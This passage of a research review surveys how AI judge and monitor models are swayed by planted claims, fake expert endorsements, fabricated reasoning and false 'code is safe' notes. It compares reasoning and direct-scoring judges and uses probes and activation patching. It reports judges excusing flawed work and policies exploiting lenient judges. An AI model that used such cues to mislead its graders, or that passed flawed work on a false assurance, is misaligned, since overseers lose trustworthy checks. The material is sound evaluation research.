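| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

The visible reasoning made the weaker judges much more likely to accept wrong answers. It made DeepSeek and Claude less likely to accept them, which Tu and colleagues interpret as strong judges sometimes using the reasoning as evidence. Claude's agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so any judge that rejected more answers would tend to look more accurate. Claude also rejected 44% of correct answers, up from about 9%. Its d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.6, and DeepSeek's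 from 1.5 to 1.4. These falls could be chance, since only 116 answers were correct, but there is no sign that the reasoning made either judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B's d′ fell from 1.0 to 0.65, so it seems to have become somewhat worse at telling them apart as well as more lenient, which was not the case with the code comments.

The same weakness raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge on grade-school mathematics, where 94% of the answers were correct. When it saw the reasoning, it accepted almost every answer, and its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers with the reasoning, compared with 12 without it.

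When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more of them after seeing its reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect this happened because its mistakes were more plausible.

To test what the judges were reacting to, they also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning. In a set where 44.8% of answers were correct, GPT-4o's overall acceptance rate dropped from 48.6% to 18.4% when the facts came at the start, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. When all the inserted statements were false, the rates were 23.4% and 36.2%. The interruption clearly affected GPT-4o's judgments, but whether the inserted statements were true made little difference. A judge that was following the argument step by step should have ignored the irrelevant facts.

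### Repeats on newer models

Moon and colleagues used 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, and newer models may respond differently. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the experiment in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They asked eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. In accompanying text, they told the models that a principal security engineer or a junior developer had written the code, or that an automated analysis had marked it safe or vulnerable.

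On C and C++ code, five open-weight models detected flaws less often when told that the senior engineer had written the code, by 18 points on average. The stated author made little difference to the newer commercial models. Claude's detection rate differed by less than a point and Gemini's by about 4. GPT 5.2's detection rate was 4 points higher for the senior engineer's code, but it didn't check that code better. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine flawed pieces of code that GPT 5.2 flagged only when told that the senior engineer had written them, and found that it had identified the real flaw in just two.

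A credential had almost no effect on Claude in 2026, as in the earlier experiment, but an explicit statement about the code itself still had a large effect. Claude's detection rate was 28 points lower when it was told that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe than when it was told the analysis had marked it vulnerable. Compared with a neutral prompt, the "safe" report alone lowered detection by 12 points, while a vaguer statement that the code had passed its checks lowered it by about 2.

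The shift in leniency also reappears. Across 48 combinations of model and cue, each extra point of detection came with almost one extra point of false alarms (a slope of 0.994). Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the cues change how willing a model is to flag code, without improving its ability to find flaws. The data fit this but are a weak test of whether cues damage that ability. Half of the C and C++ samples were flawed, and only 49% to 55% of the models' warnings were right, so the models had little ability to tell flawed code from sound code that the cues could damage. The output format also limited explanations to ten words, too few for a written check.

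Liu and Gao (2026) ran a more precise test in *Trusting the Tool*, because the claims they showed models were specific enough to check against the code. They gave models notes about C and C++ functions, supposedly from a program-analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing one was missing. For comparison, the models also saw true notes about the same operations.

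The false assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 points for one DeepSeek model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven further models. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models also disputed false alarms in their written answers far more often than false assurances. This suggests that the models could check such claims, and that a claim's content influenced whether they did. A response's claims about itself are nearly always assurances, which these models tended to accept.

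An earlier trial by Liu and Gao suggests the same. One model's statements about individual pieces of code were almost always accurate, but in several cases it abandoned its own correct judgment and followed a note instead.

Not every test on recent models finds an effect. Thornton (2026) added comments arguing that vulnerable code was safe and found no significant overall change in detection across eight models. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) points out that the comments still caused 28 individual misses in that study. The benchmark had only 100 samples, too few to reliably detect an effect of a few points.

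None of these studies repeats Moon and colleagues' design exactly, with a plain claim of correctness, matched correct and wrong programs, and a judge free to reason at length. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) have set up a similar experiment in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, and plan a later study that adds a note from the code's author. Their first study, from November 2026, tested current models without such a note. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 55 wrong code changes that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and could write and run its own tests. It accepted 67% of the changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. Some of these verdicts are debatable, because for 32 of the 55 changes the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked.

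## Reasoning-trained judges compared with judges that score directly

Most of the judges described so far were not trained to reason at length and wrote a short explanation at most. Longer reasoning can help a judge work out the answer independently, but it can also produce more arguments for accepting a response's claims about itself. THEATER, a benchmark that is the largest comparison of the two types, concluded that reasoning models are less robust. Its figures only weakly support this, and comparisons that switch reasoning on and off in the same model mostly favour reasoning.

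### What THEATER tested and found

Wang and colleagues built THEATER to test whether text that only looks like reasoning misleads judges. They tested 17 models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. Ten were reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, o1 and GPT-5, and seven were ordinary models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Each judge chose between two responses in eight datasets of 100 items each. Four datasets contained preference pairs, in which the better response is partly a matter of taste. The other four contained exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer.

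The planted text was either a short cue or fabricated reasoning. The short cues imitated a pause for thought with a repeated "wait", the phrase "let me think", or a phrase announcing second thoughts. They appeared between the two responses, and the wrong response always came second. The fabricated reasoning came after both responses, which were in random order, and always favoured the wrong one. It was a one-sentence endorsement appealing to experts or common knowledge, a false argument of several steps, or an invented change of mind that began with the right answer.

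Short cues lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points on the preference data in the worst cases, and by 2 to 9 points on the factual data. On preference data, o1's accuracy fell from 79% to 65%. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary models had a robustness rate about 10% higher than reasoning models did on both kinds of data.

Fabricated reasoning lowered accuracy more, especially on factual questions. The table shows average accuracy (%) on chemistry and on Truthy-DPO, a set of preference pairs about factual accuracy.

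| Planted text | Truthy-DPO, ordinary models | Truthy-DPO, reasoning models | Chemistry, ordinary models | Chemistry, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 63 | 78 | 76 |
| One-sentence endorsement | 49 | 44 | 42 | 55 |
| False argument of several steps | 60 | 60 | 43 | 59 |
| Invented change of mind | 56 | 53 | 39 | 58 |

The first row comes from the short-cue experiment, where the wrong response always came second, so the drops are approximate. On Truthy-DPO, the one-sentence endorsement caused a larger drop than either of the longer texts, and the two types of judge were affected about equally. On chemistry, ordinary models lost 35 to 39 points regardless of which text was planted, and chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. Reasoning models lost 17 to 21 points.

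Of the results in THEATER, the chemistry result is closest to the problem of a response's claims about itself. The planted text is a claim that a particular answer is right, and a judge can check this by working out the answer. Reasoning models resisted the claim better, though far from completely.

### Does more thinking make a judge less robust?

Wang and colleagues describe a "more thinking, less robust" paradox. Their main evidence is the robustness rate under short cues, where the gap is smaller than their summary suggests. Averaging their figures for each dataset shows that ordinary models' rate is 5.5 points higher on preference data (80.3% against 74.8%) and 3.8 points higher on factual data. Reasoning models also lost slightly less accuracy, dropping 5 points against 7 for ordinary models on preference data and 2.6 against 3.5 on factual data.

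On preference data, reasoning models changed more verdicts than ordinary models but lost less accuracy, because a larger share of their changes went from wrong to right. In a choice between two responses, every changed verdict goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so we can calculate how often each happened from the robustness rate and the change in accuracy. Ordinary models went from right to wrong on about 13.5 of every 100 pairs and from wrong to right on about 6. For reasoning models, the figures were about 15 and 10.

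The cues were meant to push judges towards the second response, which was always wrong, so they can't easily explain the changes from wrong to right that make up most of the gap between the two types of judge. Randomness is a more likely explanation. Every model ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes its output vary from run to run, and a judge that samples hundreds of words before its verdict has more chances to reach a different one. Subtracting that randomness would require knowing how often each judge repeats its verdict on unaltered pairs, which THEATER's two measures don't include.

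The two groups of models differ in more than reasoning. Half of the reasoning group consists of o1-mini and four smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, meaning that it fine-tuned existing models on R1's output. The ordinary group includes several large flagship models. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model trails Qwen2.5-32B by nearly 15 points in robustness, though their accuracy is similar. These two models are a closer match than the group averages.

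But the results at that size are different on chemistry with fabricated reasoning. Averaged over the three kinds of text, Qwen2.5-32B was right 33% of the time, DeepSeek's distilled model 64%, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, 32%. All three descend from the same base model, so the two reasoning models differ mainly in how their developers trained them. That difference affected accuracy as much as the difference between reasoning and not reasoning.

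Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. In a preliminary test with 100 history questions, o1's accuracy fell by six points, which requires at least six changed verdicts, but its robustness rate of 96% allows only four. Reasoning models' average accuracy on Truthy-DPO with the repeated "wait" is 57% in one set of results and 67% in another. Gaps of a few points between groups therefore deserve little weight.

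### THEATER's traces and prompts

To explain the effects, Wang and colleagues read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with and without planted text, and counted expressions of doubt and confidence. They conclude that short cues inflate a judge's confidence, and that judges adopt fabricated reasoning as their own.

The published traces are poor evidence for the first conclusion. In a question about proteins, the judge reaches the right answer with and without the cue "let me think". Its choice changes from B to A because the two versions list the options in opposite orders, though the number of doubtful phrases does fall from four to one when the cue is present. In a question about the deep web, the judge is again right both times. Its preference changes only in the third short-cue trace, where it compares two reasonable replies to a request for a nearby restaurant.

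There is better evidence of absorption on the same restaurant question, where R1 was shown a planted claim that many experts preferred one of the replies. R1 repeated the claim, wrote that it still needed to reason the matter through, and then argued for the experts' choice, adding that they probably preferred it because it offered a solution. R1 should have tested the endorsement but explained it instead, although its choice was defensible on the merits. A chemistry trace is less clear, because the planted sentence that R1 copied almost word for word mostly described the standard method for such problems.

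Wang and colleagues also tried two prompts, one warning against superficial reasoning and one asking the judge to reflect on its own reasoning. On chemistry questions with the repeated "wait", the reflection prompt raised reasoning models' accuracy from 77% to 87%. The same models averaged 76% with neither the cue nor an added prompt, so the reflection prompt probably made them better at the questions in general, beyond undoing any effect of the cue. On chemistry questions with fabricated reasoning, the warning raised reasoning models' accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

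On Truthy-DPO, the reflection prompt lowered reasoning models' average accuracy by up to 8 points. This loss comes entirely from o1-mini, whose accuracy fell from 99% to 20%, while the other nine reasoning models barely changed on average. The right response always came first in this test, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 100%. The prompt may have changed which position o1-mini favoured, in which case the drop is little evidence about whether reflection helps a judge.

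### Professors, citations and majorities

The text planted in THEATER mostly imitated thinking. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, planted appeals to authority and to majority opinion. It also compared reasoning models with ordinary models that were more closely related to them than those in THEATER. DeepSeek trained R1 from the base model of V3, and made R1-70b by distilling R1 into Llama 3.3 70B. The study's sample prompt limits the answer to a letter, so the ordinary models were scoring directly.

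On factual questions, a sentence after the options stated that a named professor had endorsed a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after that sentence was added.

| Judge | Type | Mathematics | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 60 → 33 | 51 → 20 | 67 → 49 | 78 → 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 94 → 91 | 91 → 78 | 69 → 52 | 82 → 70 |
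| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 41 → 29 | 40 → 20 | 69 → 52 | 76 → 70 |
| R1-70b | Reasoning | 57 → 38 | 40 → 38 | 61 → 29 | 71 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 53 → 43 | 53 → 38 | 74 → 75 | 80 → 78 |

The reasoning-trained judge lost fewer points than its related model in one pair and more in the other. R1 lost 11 points on average and V3 lost 22, but R1-70b lost 20 and Llama 3.3 lost 14. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, lost the least.

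In the first pair, R1's whole advantage over V3 lies in mathematics and chemistry, where R1 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly without the professor. In history and psychology, where R1's accuracy without the professor was little higher than V3's, the professor harmed both judges' performance equally. This is what we would expect if reasoning protects a judge only when it can work out the answer for itself.

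R1-70b fits this pattern less well, but its scores are unstable. Without planted text, it scored 57% on mathematics in this experiment and 37% in the study's experiment on majorities. Each set had 100 questions with ten options each, and the judge had to choose the right answer, which is closer to answering a question than to grading a response.

In one published trace, R1 was asked about the long-term effects of the emancipation of the Russian serfs. Its reasoning gave grounds for doubting the option that the professor endorsed, then expressed hesitation about contradicting a professor, and R1 chose that option without confidence. As in the power-strip example from Moon and colleagues, the judge's verdict went against evidence in its own reasoning. The published trace is condensed and includes the researchers' own labels, so it is only an illustration.

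On preference data, the appeal to authority took a different form. In the study's example, the wrong response itself contains a book citation, which makes the appeal much more like a self-claim. It did little harm to either type of judge. On one dataset it raised average accuracy by 8 points, because judges avoided the response with the citation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation may have triggered more careful checking. But GPT-4o gained 14 points and R1 gained 13, so long reasoning wasn't necessary for the gain. The judges may have found a bracketed citation out of place, as the typed decision models in Lukassen and colleagues' tests seem to have done.

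The study concludes that reasoning models are less swayed by claims of authority on preference data than on factual data. Since the claim's wording and position also differed between the two, the comparison can't show that the type of question was responsible. By contrast, a sentence after the two responses asserting that 90% of people preferred the worse one caused large losses on preference data and small ones on factual data. On preference data, the reasoning models lost less than the related models without reasoning training. R1 lost 21 points compared with V3's 33, and R1-70b lost 28 compared with Llama's 37. These figures contradict the study's heading that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority opinion.

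The study also tested the forerunner of THEATER's short cues, a "wait" phrase placed between responses. The phrase made R1 favour the later response, but it had the same effect on V3, and the researchers suspect DeepSeek's training data caused this.

In chemistry, prompting reduced the professor's influence on the judges. Asking them to reflect on possible bias raised average accuracy from 39% to 55%, and warning them specifically about authority raised it to 53%. With the reflection prompt, R1 recovered to 87%, close to the 91% it scored without the professor, while V3 reached only 34%, compared with its original 51%. Prompting a judge to check seems to help more when the judge is able to carry out the check.

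### The same model with reasoning switched on and off

Some recent models can answer with or without reasoning first, so comparing the two modes holds a model's knowledge and most of its training constant. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with small Qwen3 models judging pairs of responses. In the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised accuracy from 77% to 96% on mathematics and coding pairs and from 60% to 79% on deliberately difficult chat pairs, but by only one point on easy chat pairs. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed near or below 50% on difficult chat and safety pairs in both modes, so a judge needs some ability before reasoning can help.

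Jayarao and colleagues then added various cues to 1,000 pairs and measured how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict. The last row shows a control, a sentence about one responder volunteering at an animal shelter.

| Added text | Verdicts unchanged, no reasoning | Verdicts unchanged, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| A responder is "Human Expert", "ChatGPT" or "Qwen3" | 91.2% | 93.2% |
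| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% |

The identity label is the closest of these to a claim of authority, but the judge kept its verdict about as often with the label as with the animal shelter. Most of the changed verdicts therefore look like general instability, which reasoning reduced. With the label, the improvement was almost entirely on mathematics and coding pairs, where the share of unchanged verdicts rose from 86.5% to 96.6%. On both kinds of chat pair, reasoning made the judge slightly more likely to change its verdict. This matches the pattern in R1 and V3, where reasoning helps when the judge can work something out.

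*Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, suggests the same conclusion, although it used no planted claims. It switched reasoning on and off in the InternVL3.5 models and compared two variants of Qwen3-VL. Reasoning improved the 8-billion-parameter judges on every measure, with larger gains on verifiable problems than on open-ended writing. Larger judges gained little, and reasoning sometimes increased their biases.

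The comparison with the most current models is *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Sixteen models graded 2,904 records of coding agents at work, scoring the severity of failures from 1 to 10. Another model had edited these failures into the records, including exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions. Each judge graded every record once with its built-in reasoning off and once with it on a high setting, although two Gemini models could only reduce theirs to a minimum.

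Reasoning raised the small judges' rank correlation with the reference scores by 0.06 to 0.09, where a correlation of 1 means identical rankings of the records. Most frontier models barely changed. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.012, and GPT-5.5's scores moved slightly closer to the reference scores at an extra cost of $0.10 per record.

Reasons may still help a strong judge. Apollo Research's output format required a detailed, structured rationale whether built-in reasoning was on or off, so Apollo was testing chain-of-thought judges in both settings. Judges typically first stated a score 60% to 80% of the way through the output, after much of the rationale. Apollo suggests that the required rationale may already provide most of the benefit. Judges that wrote longer rationales were no more accurate on average.

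Apollo did not plant any claims by agents about their own work, and a group of models produced the reference scores, so the experiment measures how closely judges agree with those models, not whether false assurances change their scores. One example does include such a claim, from an agent that put a website token into a file and correctly explained that such tokens are public. The reference severity was 2. Two Gemini models fully accepted the explanation and scored the action 1, while GPT-5.5 scored it 7 despite acknowledging that the token carried few privileges. All these judges had reasoning on, but they disagreed widely about how much the explanation should count.

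### Changing one's mind after contrary evidence

A judge that reads an assurance early in a response may form a favourable opinion and then need to revise it. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) measured this kind of revision in *DERELAB*, though not in grading. Their benchmark gives a model general rules about things with invented names, asks whether a conclusion follows, and then supplies new facts one at a time. A program computes the correct answer after each fact.

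The researchers' measure of confirmation bias compares two situations in which the model currently believes the conclusion:

bias gap = accuracy when new evidence supports the belief − accuracy when new evidence defeats it

Turning reasoning on reduced Qwen3-32B's gap from 0.670 to 0.008 on puzzles about rules with exceptions, and from 0.30 to 0.07 on puzzles about properties inherited through a hierarchy. In the rule puzzles where the correct answer changed, the model kept its initial answer 48% of the time with reasoning off and 3% of the time with it on.

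This is the largest benefit in any single-model comparison, but Sadhu and colleagues also found that one reasoning model, GPT-5-mini, did badly, with a gap of 0.67 on the same rule puzzles. When new evidence defeated its conclusion, it correctly described the evidence as weakening that conclusion 95% of the time but gave the correct revised answer only 20% of the time.

The puzzles also contain everything needed to reach the answer and make no attempt to persuade, so they are easier to judge than real sources. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, asked models to combine conflicting estimates from four workplace sources, one of which sometimes supported its figure with an impossibly narrow margin of error. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw such a claim alone and reviewed its statistics, it identified the flaw every time. When the claim appeared among the other sources, the model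 questioned it in its reasoning in 29% of cases, and in about half of those it then endorsed the source anyway. The four sources were colleagues and institutions, so this task also differs from grading, but a judge has to make the same kind of judgment when an answer asserts its own reliability.

### What else differed between the judges

A judge might reasonably give some weight to a comment from its user and none to a response's praise of itself, so a loss when a claim is outside the response doesn't predict an equal loss when it is inside. THEATER's text stood outside both responses, where a judge could take it for a comment from the user. The professor's endorsement was also outside the options. Hwang and colleagues put claims inside the solutions, but none of their 14 judges was reasoning-trained.

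Mammen and colleagues tested the ordinary and reasoning versions of Olmo-3.1-32B, which are well matched. When a professor endorsed a wrong option, the models' scores on algebra fell by 16.5 and 17 points, respectively. When a physician did so, their scores on one medical set fell by 26 and 28 points. But neither model wrote any reasoning before answering, so these near-identical losses are not evidence against reasoning.

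Differences in ability are the hardest to remove from these comparisons. Reasoning often raises a judge's accuracy even without planted text, and a judge that has the right answer has less need to rely on a response's claims about itself. This benefit of reasoning may disappear when the judge can't check the claim. A fair test would switch reasoning on and off in one model, place true and false self-claims inside responses, including some the judge can check and some it can't, and report results separately for correct and wrong responses. None of the comparisons here does all of this. Liu and colleagues' comparison of matched Qwen3 judges, one group trained to reason and the other to score directly, comes closer to a fair test in a different way, because policies trained against the judges were rewarded for exploiting whatever each would accept.

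In the table, "direct" means that the ordinary model gave only its choice, and "ordinary" is used where the comparison doesn't depend on that.

| Comparison | What was held fixed | Kind of claim or cue | Task | Which judge type did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THEATER, short cues | Items and cues, but not the models | Phrases imitating thought, between responses | Choosing between two responses | Ordinary models kept more verdicts; reasoning models lost slightly less accuracy |
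| THEATER, fabricated reasoning | Items and planted text, but not the models | Endorsement or false argument, after both responses | Choosing between two responses | About equal on Truthy-DPO; reasoning models on chemistry |
| *Assessing Judging Bias*, V3 and R1 | Base model | Professor's endorsement of a wrong option | Ten-option factual questions | Reasoning, in mathematics and chemistry only |
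| *Assessing Judging Bias*, Llama 3.3 and R1-70b | Underlying Llama model | Professor's endorsement of a wrong option | Ten-option factual questions | Direct, on average |
| *Assessing Judging Bias*, both pairs | Model lineage | Majority preference for the worse response | Preference pairs | Reasoning |
| Mammen and colleagues, Olmo pair | Model family and size | Expert's endorsement of a wrong option | Multiple-choice questions | About equal, but neither model wrote any reasoning |
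| Jayarao and colleagues | The same model | Identity labels and majority opinion | Choosing between two responses | Reasoning; with labels, mainly on mathematics and code |
| *Multi-Crit*, InternVL3.5 | The same model | None | Judging responses to image tasks | Reasoning for small judges; little difference for large ones |
| Apollo Research | The same model, with a rationale required in both settings | None planted | Scoring the severity of agents' failures | Extra reasoning for small judges; little difference for most frontier ones |
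| Sadhu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | The same model | Evidence against an existing belief | Updating beliefs, not grading | Reasoning, by a wide margin |

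## What judges' written reasoning and internal activations show

A judge can miss an error that it wouldn't make itself. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 misgraded answers to basic maths problems that it solved when asked separately. They saw the same weakness in GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

In a small test, GPT-4 wrongly accepted answers in 14 of 20 gradings. That fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem without seeing the answers and was then given its solution as a reference for grading. The difference between 6 and 3 could be chance, but it is consistent with the cases in which GPT-4 copied an answer's mistakes when it was supposed to solve the problem independently. The remaining failures may have occurred because the reference was wrong or because GPT-4 ignored a correct one.

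Larger tests have found the same gap. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models from several families were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks. The models accepted correct answers more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. Explicit grading criteria helped them check answers.

All of this evidence comes from judges' verdicts. To find out why a capable judge accepts a bad answer, researchers have also classified judges' written reasoning, and have read and altered the judges' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

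### Right answers with broken reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether judges notice bad reasoning that ends in a right answer. They used 1,001 flawed solutions to grade-school and competition maths problems. Every solution kept the original problem's correct answer. The flaws were of four kinds:

- **Missing premise:** the problem no longer includes a fact needed to solve it, but the solution uses that fact anyway.
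- **Shuffled steps:** the steps appear in random order.
- **Missing step:** the solution leaves out an essential inference.
- **Circular argument:** the solution asserts the answer in confident academic language without deriving it.

Nine reasoning models graded each solution from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning no flaws. Sun and colleagues counted a flawed solution as caught if it scored below 3. The models also solved the original problems, graded sound solutions, and graded solutions with wrong answers. For comparison, 195 people in the United States did the same four tasks on a smaller set of grade-school problems.

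| Task | Nine reasoning models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or higher | 80.8% |
| Giving full marks to a sound solution | 90.5% or higher | 83.1% |
| Marking down a solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or higher | 80.3% |
| Marking down flawed reasoning with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

On the last task, o1 had the lowest score and Claude Fable 5 the highest. GPT-5 caught 51.6% of the flawed solutions, DeepSeek-R1 53.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%. The models wrote more when grading these solutions than when solving the problems, so the failures didn't come from a lack of effort. People, by contrast, spent less time grading than solving.

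Sun and colleagues conclude that people have a much smaller gap between solving and grading than models do. But people were also stricter, marking down 17% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. On these figures, GPT-5's d′, which measures how well a judge separates good from bad, is between 1.35 and 1.87, and people's is about 1.6. Much of people's lead over GPT-5 may therefore come from strictness. The models' problems were also harder because they included competition maths.

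The models caught most circular arguments, but many struggled with shuffled steps, and all of them did poorly on missing steps, where people were also close to chance. Some of these failures may reflect disagreement about what counts as a flaw. The grading instructions listed logical leaps as a significant error, and one worked example gave a shuffled solution 1 out of 3, but none of the six examples had a missing step. A grader who can easily fill in a missing step might reasonably think the omission too small to penalise.

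Written reasoning doesn't seem to cause the problem. Sun and colleagues ran the same test on three process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, and on Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each grade. Only one of the four, GenPRM-7B, writes out its checks. The four caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flawed solutions. They also did best on circular arguments, catching 74% to 91%, and did poorly on missing steps, catching 18% to 49%.

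### How the judges handled the flaws

The traces published with THEATER were a few selected examples. Sun and colleagues instead had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the judges' rationales systematically. Where a company hides its model's full reasoning, they used the company's summary.

One label described how the judge worked. In *independent solving*, the judge solves the problem and compares its answer with the solution's. In *step tracing*, it goes through the solution line by line. The other label described what the judge did about the flaw:

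- **Blind endorsement:** the judge misses the flaw and praises the reasoning.
- **Forced rationalization:** the judge notices something odd but invents a reason to excuse it.
- **Strict rejection:** the judge identifies the flaw and takes marks off.

DeepSeek-R1's grading of one math solution is a clear example of forced rationalization. In the problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution works out that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that he rode 25 miles between stops, without showing the subtraction of 15. R1 identified the missing step, inferred that the student must have done it internally, and gave full marks.

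GPT 6 Astra was similarly generous to a circular solution to a problem about cars and trucks. It credited the solution with an equation it didn't contain and dismissed the invented principles as a matter of style. The grade wasn't absurd, though, because amid the jargon the solution did include a check that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, which confirms the answer without deriving it.

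When a flawed solution reached the right answer, the judges often solved the problem themselves, confirmed the answer, and then endorsed or excused the reasoning. They made far fewer excuses when the answer was wrong. Sun and colleagues call this answer confirmation bias.

The exact shares of each behaviour are uncertain. Claude Haiku 5.5's labels for how the judge worked matched human labels on 73% of 100 rationales, compared with about 51% expected by chance. Of the 47 rationales it labelled as independent solving, people agreed with the label on only 29. Its instructions also defined independent solving as including a failure to look closely at the student's steps, so part of the finding follows from the definition.

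The second label could also be ambiguous. GPT-5.4 recalculated every figure in a shuffled solution, wrote that the order was not ideal, and gave full marks. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled this blind endorsement, even though GPT-5.4 had pointed out the problem.

### Looking for the flaw in the judge's activations

A rationale may not reflect what determined the verdict, so Sun and colleagues also examined the activations of four open-weight models: GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. In this experiment, the judges reasoned before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

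The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read one property from a model's activations. Here the property was whether the solution's reasoning was valid:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

In this formula, h is the list of activations at the end of the solution, just before the judge starts writing. Training sets the weights w and the constant b.

The first probe was trained on sound solutions that the judge had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. On new examples of these two kinds, the probe was right about 89% of the time in GPT-oss-20B, but on flawed solutions that the judge had accepted, it was right less than half the time. Sun and colleagues infer that a right answer can corrupt the judge's internal representation of bad reasoning.

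A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to predict the judge's verdict instead of whether the reasoning was valid. It could have done so because the judge accepted every sound solution in the training examples and rejected every flawed one. Such a probe would always be wrong about flawed solutions that the judge accepted.

Another probe avoids this problem because its training examples included flawed solutions that the judge had accepted. It still performed close to chance on new solutions of that kind in GPT-oss-20B, which suggests that the activations contained little usable sign of the flaw. But the results differed considerably between types of flaw. For each type, the table shows the percentage of flawed solutions that the judge rejected, then the percentage that the probe identified as invalid.

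| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: judge, probe | Qwen3-4B: judge, probe | Qwen3-235B: judge, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7, 97.3 | 88.3, 95.8 | 100.0, 98.1 |
| Missing premise | 68.2, 66.4 | 63.0, 68.0 | 73.2, 78.0 |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8, 84.0 | 17.2, 84.1 | 50.0, 92.5 |
| Missing step | 41.1, 56.9 | 13.7, 65.5 | 37.5, 70.0 |

GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8% of the shuffled solutions, while the probe identified 84.0% of them. The probe must therefore have identified at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the judge accepted, even if it also identified every one that the judge rejected. The near-chance average thus combines very different results for different types of flaw.

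Sun and colleagues take the gap on shuffled and missing steps as a sign that the judges often detected the flaw internally but passed the solution anyway. That may be true, but a shuffled solution often ends with an early step, and a probe could pick up this visible feature of the text even if the judge never treated it as a fault.

The researchers also trained probes on activations from ten points in the judge's reasoning. When GPT-oss-20B went on to accept a flawed solution, the estimated probability that the reasoning was valid started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. These probes, too, may have been predicting the verdict rather than validity. If so, GPT-oss-20B had not decided to accept the solution when it began to write, but moved towards acceptance as it reasoned. The rationale would then be part of how the judge reached its verdict, not just a later justification.

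### Changing the answer inside the model

Probes show what can be read from activations, but not what affects the verdict. To test that, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input:

1. They took flawed solutions that the judge had accepted and made a copy of each with the final answer raised by one, so that it was now wrong.
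2. They ran the judge on the copy and saved its activations at the position of the answer.
3. They ran the judge on the original solution, replacing its activations at that position with the saved ones.
4. They let the judge reason to a verdict, and counted how often it changed from correct to incorrect.

For comparison, they also simply changed the number in the text.

| Judge | Number changed in the text | Activations replaced at every layer | Activations replaced at one layer |
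|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Replacing the activations at every layer is almost the same as changing the number in the text, so the similarity between the first two columns is expected. The last column is more informative because it covers replacing the activations only at the layer where the probe worked best, which reversed 44.1% of Qwen3-235B's verdicts.

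The experiment shows that the final answer influences the verdict, but not that a wrong answer makes the judge examine the reasoning more carefully. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B at first accepted a circular solution to an algebra problem. After patching, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was wrong, but did not object to the circular reasoning.

When the text contained a wrong number, GPT-oss-20B still accepted 30.2% of the solutions and Qwen3-4B accepted 49.5%, even though both the reasoning and the answer were now wrong. These high false-acceptance rates come from solutions whose flaws the judge had already missed once, so they don't apply to wrong answers in general.

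### What this means for claims about a response

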